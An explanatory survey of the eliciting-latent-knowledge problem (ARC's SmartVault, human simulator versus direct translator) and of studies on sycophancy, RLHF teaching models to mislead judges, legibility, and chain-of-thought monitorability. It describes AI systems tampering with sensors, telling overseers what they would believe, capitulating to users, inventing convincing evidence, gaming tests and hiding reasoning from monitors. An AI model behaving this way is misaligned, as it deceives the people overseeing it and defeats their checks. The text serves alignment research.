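The obvious response is to ask the model what happened, and Christiano described the simplest way to train a model to answer. Developers train one model both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, such as "Why did Alice just wire $1,000 into my bank account?" They train the question-answering only on questions that people can reliably answer. The overseer wants facts about the world rather than the reasons behind a decision. If the model bought a stock because it expects a merger, she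 wants to hear about the merger.

Christiano distinguished two policies, or rules for choosing outputs, that the model might learn. The intended policy is to answer as well as the model can from what it has inferred. The instrumental policy is to give whichever answer the model predicts will get the lowest loss. The two policies give the same answers on the training questions, because the lowest-loss answer there is the correct one. Their answers differ if, for example, the model has inferred that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and people looking at the same evidence would never guess it. A model following the intended policy would mention the blackmail, and one following the instrumental policy would not.

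Christiano calls information inaccessible if nobody can check it and a model doesn't produce it as a by-product of learning things that people can check. A person can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking. The figure on a bank statement is easy to check, but the amount the account holder could really withdraw may not be.

Developers could penalize a model for giving implausible or inconsistent answers to questions they can't check. But they have to compute this penalty from what they can see, and a model that predicts those observations well can also predict the penalty. Instead of answering "Is Alice happy?", it can answer "Which answer will the person asking find most believable?" This substitution works better when the model understands its training better.

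### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the best-known version of the problem. In it, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. The building has a camera and too many locks, sensors and other devices for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI's main part is a predictor, which uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through sequences of actions, and people (or a model trained to predict their judgments) rate the predicted videos. The AI then carries out the sequence whose video is rated highest.

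The predictor is an analysis of data, since its loss compares its predicted video with what the camera recorded. The search, however, scores plans by how things look to people. Suppose one plan locks the doors and has a 90% chance of keeping the diamond safe. Another plays the camera a recording of the diamond, so the video has a 99% chance of looking fine whatever happens in the room. A person who judges by the video will prefer the second plan.

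More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently complicated plan might fool any set of cameras, and the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system. The researchers want to use what the predictor has already computed. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will put a screen in front of the lens, the screen must be represented somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't have predicted the picture so well. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

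ARC's first attempt adds a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The developers train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a much stronger AI is in charge.

To see how this could fail, suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first. The variables might range from whether a thief is in the building to the voltage on a wire. The person who labels the training cases also reasons with a Bayes net, which has its own variables. She watches the video, looks at the actions, infers the values of her other variables, and uses them to answer the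 question.

The developers want a reporter that translates between the two networks. The person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The reporter would find the diamond among these points and pick the matching value. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

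The reporter could also ignore nearly everything the predictor has worked out, run the person's own inference on only the video and the sequence of actions, and report what she would conclude. This kind of reporter is called the human simulator. It fills in the person's variables with what she would believe, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what she ought to believe. If a thief steals the diamond and leaves a perfect picture of it on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

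Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real network won't reason with a tidy Bayes net. They use one because they want methods that work in the worst case, which rules out any method that fails in such a simple case.

Showing the person all the data wouldn't remove the gap. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that sends its owner both its camera picture and its laser rangefinder readings. The owner has the same data as the drone, but he sees the laser readings only as a cloud of points, while the drone can infer distances from them. A simulation of the owner wouldn't know the distances either.

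### Equal losses, and what label errors do

The labels came from people, so a reporter that predicts people's answers fits the labels perfectly. If people make no mistakes in the training cases and the predictor has also worked out what happened, the direct translator fits the labels perfectly too. Both reporters then give the same answers in the training cases, so they have the same loss, and the data gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

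Friedl and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, a model trained to classify code as correct or incorrect. An engineer supplies the labels, all of them correct. The model may learn to recognise correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. Nobody can tell which until someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

In practice, labellers make mistakes. Suppose that the SmartVault's developers collect 1,000 yes-or-no questions, that 20 of the labels are wrong because the video misled the labeller, and that the predictor correctly represented what happened in every case. The direct translator gives the true answer all 1,000 times, so it disagrees with 20 labels and has an error rate of 2% when measured against them. The human simulator repeats the labeller's mistakes, so its measured error rate is zero.

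The logarithmic loss that developers commonly use makes the gap look larger. If each reporter gives 99% to the answer it favours, the human simulator's average loss is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.010$. The direct translator's is

$$\frac{980 \times (-\ln 0.99) + 20 \times (-\ln 0.01)}{1000} \approx 0.102$$

which is about ten times as high. Training that goes by the loss alone will move towards the human simulator, and it will do so *because* the direct translator told the truth 20 times when the labeller was wrong.

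A stronger AI in charge of the vault might tamper with the camera so well that no person could tell. If it does this in 100 cases and the diamond is gone each time, the direct translator reports all 100 losses and the human simulator reports none. If the developers then have the same people label these 100 cases to get more training data, every new label will be wrong.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
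|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with 1,000 correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreements when 20 labels are wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Losses reported in 100 cases of undetectable tampering | 100 | 0 |
| Disagreements after adding those cases to the training set | 120 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,100 |

So extra labels can make things worse if they come from cases that people misjudge.

The human simulator's advantage depends on the type of mistake. Anyone who simulates how the labeller reads the video can predict an error she made by misreading it, but not one she made because her finger slipped. If 15 of the 20 errors had been slips, the human simulator would have got those 15 wrong as well, and its advantage would have shrunk to 5 questions.

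Friedl and colleagues state the argument as two theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable one given the model's beliefs, so a weak model can be honest but wrong. They also prove that a sufficiently capable model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which gives developers some reason to hope that rewarding true answers will produce an honest model.

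Their first theorem on training is that if the person or program grading the answers makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" model simulates the grader. The second assumes that the grades in training are perfect but that the grader would make mistakes somewhere outside training. Training that does not favor one robustly capable model over another may then still produce one that simulates the grader.

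A "robustly capable" model gets the best possible score under every change in the kind of cases it meets, which no real model does. The first theorem is therefore close to the SmartVault example with the approximations removed. If the score is the grader's opinion, a model that maximises the score everywhere must give the grader's opinion everywhere. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model use the same variables, which sets aside the problem of translating between networks that ARC considers a central difficulty.

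ARC is less worried about label errors than the theorem might suggest. Christiano and colleagues reason that a small enough number of errors wouldn't overturn a built-in preference for the direct translator, if training had one. A method that needed 10,000 examples to find the honest reporter could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, which is demanding but perhaps achievable with care. They also suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, so that labellers' doubtful judgments don't penalise honest answers. They worry more that the training they describe could find the human simulator even if the labels contained no errors.

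### Failing the overseer without trying to deceive her

The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from a video and reports that. Nothing in its definition requires it to want anything, including to deceive, but the owner of the vault still loses her diamond.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online essay, argues that many readers misunderstand the problem in this way. According to the essay, a model that learns from perfectly correct answers has little reason to take the extra step of predicting what people think. It will more likely learn to work out the answer itself, with roughly the methods people would use, and then fail on harder questions because those methods aren't good enough. The essay concludes that developers should worry about the reporter's structure, meaning whether the reporter looks up its answers in the predictor or reasons on its own.

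This seems right about the SmartVault, and it means the owner could not catch a human simulator by checking the reporter for signs of dishonesty, such as different answers when nobody is watching. A human simulator gives everyone the same answer and has no other answer to hide. The information that would have saved the diamond is in the predictor, but the reporter never used it. The essay concedes, however, that more human bias in the labels makes the model more likely to learn to predict people.

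The tampering doesn't require a schemer either, since it can happen when every part does what its builders trained or programmed it to do. In the example of the two plans, the predictor forecast the video correctly and the search chose the plan with the best score. If a human simulator answers the owner's questions about each plan, the search will still favour the plan with the recording, because that plan gets a reassuring answer as well as a reassuring picture.

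A model that pursues high ratings differs from a human simulator. Suppose an engineer asks whether a repair will last, and people with her evidence would conclude that they couldn't tell. A human simulator answers that it can't tell, but a model that pursues high ratings answers yes if raters prefer confident answers. That model might also flatter her, or talk her out of an inspection that would lower its score. A human simulator would do these things only if it were predicting a person who did.

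Christiano's instrumental policy is to choose the answer with the lowest loss. That means predicting people's answers if the loss measures agreement with them, and pleasing raters if the loss comes from ratings. He distinguishes this from a more sinister model that behaves well in training as a means to some further goal, such as gaining influence. A model could follow the instrumental policy with no goal beyond a low loss on the current question.

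The difference matters when an overseer is deciding what to fix, because a penalty for flattery does nothing about a human simulator, whose answers may be neutral in tone. Better labels and better-informed raters help against both kinds of model. The human simulator is also the less demanding assumption, because it requires only a model that predicts people well and labels that came from people.

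### Is honest reporting simpler to learn?

Many researchers doubt that training would produce the human simulator. After about seven years of conversations on the subject, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the optimists in machine learning expect sufficiently capable models to generalise in the intended way and report what they believe.

Christiano and colleagues' case for the direct translator is that it may be simpler than the human simulator, and training tends to find simpler rules when several fit the data equally well. To answer even one question, the human simulator needs a whole model of how a person sees the world, and it has to run that person's inference from the video. The direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's variables and look up the result, because the predictor has already done the inference. Christiano and colleagues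 found this argument plausible at first sight and treat it as the natural place to start.

There is some evidence that models contain the information a translator would look up. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that directions in a model's internal activations track the truth of statements even though nobody trained them to. It concludes that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it. This evidence doesn't show that ordinary training on human answers will produce the translator.

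The simplicity argument also weakens as the predictor grows. The human simulator's complexity depends on the person, who doesn't change, but the direct translator's depends on how far the predictor's variables are from the person's. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons in terms of low-level physics and a reporter that must say how many people are in a room. If atoms, molecules and solid bodies lie between the predictor's variables and the person's, the direct translator has to translate through each of those levels.

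One worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The people in this imaginary world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they explain what they see in terms of objects that drift, flicker or sit still. A direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only the people's rules for how the objects behave, which get longer much more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the human simulator has a shorter description than the direct translator.

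The predictor may also have already learned to model people, in which case the reporter can reuse that model. This seems especially likely for a language model, which is first trained to predict text that people wrote. Christiano once illustrated the point by supposing that the part of a model that translates its beliefs into words takes 10,000 bits to describe, while the part that picks out people's answers from its existing world model takes 1,000.

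These numbers are made up, but they let us compare the two arguments. Suppose a learner minimises the total length of its rule plus its errors. Each time a reporter puts 99% on the answer that the label rejects instead of on the one it gives, that total grows by $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ bits. In the SmartVault example, the 20 misleading labels add about 133 bits to the direct translator's total. The learner would still choose the direct translator if its rule were shorter than the human simulator's by more than that. With Christiano's figures, the direct translator's rule is 9,000 bits longer, and the learner rejects it even when the labels are perfect.

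Optimists can also appeal to variety in the training cases. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal condition for when feedback on cases that people understand determines the value of the rest, which is that the understood cases vary enough in the features that determine value. Suppose that the score is $a f_1 + b f_2$, where $f_1$ is 1 if the diamond is in the room and $f_2$ is 1 if it appears on camera. If the diamond is always both present and visible, feedback determines only the sum $a + b$. In a case of obvious tampering, where the diamond appears on camera but is missing from the room, the score is just $b$, and feedback on that case shows that $b$ is zero.

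This rules out a reporter that only repeats what the camera shows. But let $f_3$ be 1 if a person would conclude that the diamond is in the room. In every case that people understand correctly, $f_3$ equals $f_1$, so those cases cannot distinguish the two, however varied they are. The condition would help only if the model had no such feature, and a model that predicts people well probably has one.

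The optimists could still be right. Friedl and colleagues show that no training method that goes only by a model's behaviour can *guarantee* an honest model, but the optimists claim only that honesty is likely. Real training favours some rules over others that fit equally well, and it might favour the direct translator. When they wrote the report, Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear which reporter training would find, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in the worst case. Some later proposals change the labels or penalise the human simulator's structure, and researchers have begun to test such methods on real models. An overseer can't tell which reporter she has by asking it questions whose answers she can check, because both reporters answer those the same way.

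## What do models learn when human approval is the score?

People who rate a language model's answers may reward agreement with the user or a convincing argument for a mistake, as well as accuracy. Training on their ratings can make agreeable answers and convincing mistakes more common. Researchers have measured both effects in real models, although later work has complicated the evidence for each.

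### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to like it. If a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

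Users also attributed famous poems to the wrong poet and asked chatbots to analyze them. The chatbots often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the right poet when asked directly. So, as in the SmartVault example, they had the correct information but left it out of the answer.

To find out whether ratings reward this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that raters compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, but they also favoured more truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

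In another test, crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the correction 45% of the time. The test was severe because Sharma and colleagues had used a related reward model to pick each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. The workers were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so the test measured whether they could recognise a falsehood, not whether they liked being told they were right.

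### How training amplifies a small preference

A preference of a few percentage points can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for departing from the original model:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

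Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes for reward. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, and agreeing makes an answer win 56% of comparisons instead of 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 in score. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 35% if $\beta$ is 1, and to 83% if $\beta$ is 10. If the original model never agreed with the claim, the rate would stay at zero.

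Training can make a type of answer more common even when it scores lower on average. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. Agreeing answers then average half the score of corrections. With $\beta = 0.2$, training slightly reduces agreement, from 30% to 29%. With $\beta = 1$, it raises agreement to 71%, because the few agreeing answers that score 5 become much more common.

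This may help explain some mixed results in the earlier study. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often, but repeating users' mistakes became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The two tests started from different models, so they differed in more than the amount of optimization pressure.

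Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic, and it otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. It doesn't remove any sycophancy the original model already had. They define sycophancy as agreement with a *false* claim, so somebody has to know which claims are false. The penalty is therefore hardest to apply to questions the overseer can't answer herself.

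### Sycophancy before training on preferences

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base models trained only to predict text through to the released products. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured how far the model favoured its own answer $a$ over a suggested answer $b$:

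$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

The "push" is how much a suggestion reduces this lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. The same push of 2 will switch a model with a lead of 1 but not a model with a lead of 3. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, usually with little change in accuracy. A released model may therefore change its answers less often than its base model without giving the user's claim any less weight.

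Every base model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong, and later training mostly preserved that order. When a user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models largely kept their correct answers, but every later version gave them up more often than its base model did at the same lead. If the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", with B a wrong option, the later versions switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

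Ratings can't fully explain this. Tülu 3, one of the five families, gave way most after learning to imitate example answers, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In another family, OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of the training was responsible. Their main experiments used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) that answered with a single letter, so the rates may not hold for chatbots that reason at length before answering.

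An overseer may also be unable to tell from an answer what kind of sycophancy produced it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the text identified the right kind 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal activations separated all three perfectly from the 14th layer onward. But a difference in activations doesn't show how much each kind harms a reader. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive the answers.

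### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs from before and after it was trained on human feedback. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read.

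In the other task, the model wrote a program, and one of ten engineering or computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments on the same task, and the other on users' comparisons of chatbots on a website. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The judges evaluated outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

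| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

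The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase in that column.

Several checks suggest that the outputs had become harder to judge. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the case, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

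Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but judges found the trained model's inventions, which included some detailed economic statistics, more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test that a student wrote. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out a similar problem with citations. People can't distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced unless they check the citations, and developers skip this laborious step when they collect preferences.

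Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's activations. It had been nearly perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for human approval. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that such a result means the detector failed to transfer from one task to another, and that the activations might still contain a signal it missed.

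### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiment. The training code cut each passage to about 482 tokens. Using GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, they estimated that the model lacked enough information to find the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

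Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

They then cut the passages again but kept their other changes. Accuracy again stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the fall as the reward rose also depended on the older model or another detail they had changed.

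Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human-judge part, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, so it remains the stronger of the two results.

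Wen and colleagues stand by their interpretation. In their reply, included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, they argue that many companies also shorten inputs to save computing power. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long document. The original paper did not mention this choice.

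A reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of the rater Lang and colleagues analysed, who sees only part of what happened. The original experiment shows what training can select for when the reward can't depend on the truth. The repeat suggests that training on approval can make a model much more accurate when the evidence is available. Neither result gives a rate for today's chatbots. An overseer with three minutes for a 15-minute document is somewhere between these two conditions, and how much she can verify in that time probably matters more than the training method.

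If developers can't give raters better evidence, they might interpret the ratings differently. In an early experiment, raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes treating that approval as approval of grasping, which is what the raters believed they saw. The proposal is so far theoretical, and it would require developers to know what raters believe about each output.

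### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to reward a model for work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems, whose correct answers they already knew. They used a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, and repeated these steps:

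1. The verifier learns to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, from examples labelled right or wrong.
2. The prover writes new solutions in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its "sneaky" role it earns a high reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

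Suppose two solutions are correct, but the verifier gives the clear one a 0.9 probability of being correct and the convoluted one 0.4. Ordinary training on the final answer would reward both equally, but the helpful prover gets a higher reward for the clear one. The sneaky prover gives the verifier increasingly subtle mistakes to learn from. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover might learn to exploit a pattern in the verifier's scoring that has nothing to do with correctness.

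Over the training rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human ratings. Training only for correct answers produced the more accurate model but made its solutions harder for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for checkable solutions a "legibility tax".

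People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The human judges had no training comparable to the verifier's, so they could not adapt to each new trick as it did. The method therefore helps an overseer only if she gets the helpful version of the model. It also needs known answers to decide which role each solution fits, and an overseer doesn't have those for questions nobody can answer yet.

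Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can easily check it. A legible solution may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model could recall that the answer to a problem is 42 and then write a clean derivation that it never used. That would be fine in mathematics, where a valid derivation is enough to establish the answer. But the loan officer who wants to know whether the bank's network relied on a postcode could not find that out from a tidy argument that the applicant is a poor risk.

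### How often written reasoning mentions a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives an overseer much more to read than the answer alone, and it may reveal something the answer doesn't.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. They asked each question with and without the hint. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

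An overseer who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence most of the time. The model could use the hint without writing anything down, but in a long task it may need to write out its reasoning, because the text serves as its working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people or automated monitors could therefore catch some plans to misbehave by reading this text, though they would miss others. They call this opportunity fragile because changes in how developers train and build models could remove it, and they urge developers to measure monitorability and consider it when making training and design decisions.

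Penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning can hide those thoughts without changing what the model does. Monitorability can also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI said monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

### What the overseer can see and what she can detect

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions about one kind of evidence from another. They distinguish four tiers of access, starting with the closest to the model's workings: its internal computation; the raw reasoning trace, which is the text exactly as the model generated it; processed traces, such as a summary from the company that runs the model; and the explanation that appears in an interface or report.

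Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may leave out hesitations and corrections that would have shown a monitor how uncertain the model was. An explanation for users may lose or distort more, because a company may have optimised it for clarity, persuasiveness or compliance with policy. Li and colleagues studied raw traces, so their results may not hold for someone who sees only the summary.

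They also distinguish faithfulness from visibility and monitorability, which people often confuse with it. Reasoning is visible if an observer can read it. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline can, so monitorability, unlike faithfulness, depends on the monitor.

In the first experiment, language models looked for security flaws in code, and a jury of three other language models judged the analyses. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model, the jury gave the correct label in 42% of 59 cases, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Two people with the same information agreed moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the jury's agreement with either person was only about 0.15.

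One analysis claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. This can't happen, because the function that measures the text stops at the same null character as the functions that copy it. But the analysis was coherent, and the whole jury accepted it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflected the model's computation. When they suppressed an activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, on the edge of statistical significance. But the jury's failure doesn't depend on this result, because comparing an analysis with the code and a reference answer doesn't require knowing how the model produced the analysis.

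Their other experiment used hints like those in the study by Chen and colleagues. A monitor correctly identified whether a false appeal to an expert had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. But checking whether the final answer matched the hint would have worked just as well, so there was no evidence that the reasoning helped. About 73% of the traces that Li and colleagues examined mentioned the expert. That is much higher than the rates Chen and colleagues found, but it comes from a small, selected set of cases and a different model. Seven attempts to locate the hint's effect in a compact part of the network failed, so it is unclear whether the traces described that effect accurately.

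A stronger monitor might well have caught the mistake about null characters. Li and colleagues accept this, but point out that better monitors will need better tests. Once a monitor may be more accurate than the people who label its test cases, agreement with their labels no longer shows that the monitor is right. Li and colleagues suggest testing a claimed security flaw by running the attack.

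## Can honest answers be told apart from expected ones?

An overseer can check whether a claimed security flaw is real by running the attack. For many other questions she has no such test and must rely on the model's answers. Those answers may come from a direct translator, which reports what the model has inferred, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude, depending on what training has produced. Some researchers have looked for training methods that would favour the direct translator, mostly in theory. Others have built models for which they already know the correct answers, to test which methods can recover them.

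### Labellers who know more

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a counterexample. The breaker describes a situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, even though the predictor has computed the right one. One plausible situation is enough to reject the method, however rarely it would come up, so rejection doesn't mean that the method would usually fail.

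One proposal is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the person watching the video. An operator runs the SmartVault, tries to fool the observer, and then answers the questions herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while the observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives answers that contradict the labels, but the direct translator's answers match them whenever the predictor detected the tampering.

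The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who would check all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets a label wrong only if the predictor missed the tampering, in which case the direct translator gets it wrong too. But it would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

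AI assistants might teach the labellers the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest, but find that the labellers could still learn less than the predictor has. The predictor learned by having its parameters adjusted to fit data, whereas people learn through hypotheses and experiments they can follow, which may take more computation. A future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far less compute to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds little to the compute needed for ordinary training, and within that limit the labellers may never catch up with the predictor.

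A more speculative plan is imitative generalisation, a search for the human-readable hypothesis that best helps people predict the data. Labellers would adopt the hypothesis it found. But that hypothesis might not include familiar categories such as "diamond" and "thief", in which case the labellers couldn't use it to answer the question.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal won a prize if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC then described new counterexamples to the prize-winning ideas. Some entrants suggested training on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers, $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$, in the hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead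 learn to simulate $H(M)$, an overseer somewhat more careful than any in the data, who still misses some tampering.

### Penalties on the reporter

A developer could instead keep the labels and add a penalty to the loss. If $L(R)$ is the loss of reporter $R$ on the labelled questions and $C(R)$ measures something undesirable about it, training would minimise

$$L(R) + \lambda\, C(R)$$

With perfect labels, $L$ is the same for both reporters, so any positive $\lambda$ selects the one with the lower $C$. In the earlier example with 20 misleading labels, the direct translator's average loss was about 0.092 higher, so the penalty would also have to make up that difference.

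If $C$ is complexity, the direct translator has the advantage only while the predictor's variables are close enough to a person's, as the Game of Life example showed. Computation time looks more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, even a little work on each relevant one may take more computation than simulating the person. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make the person's inference hard enough for the direct translator to be faster.

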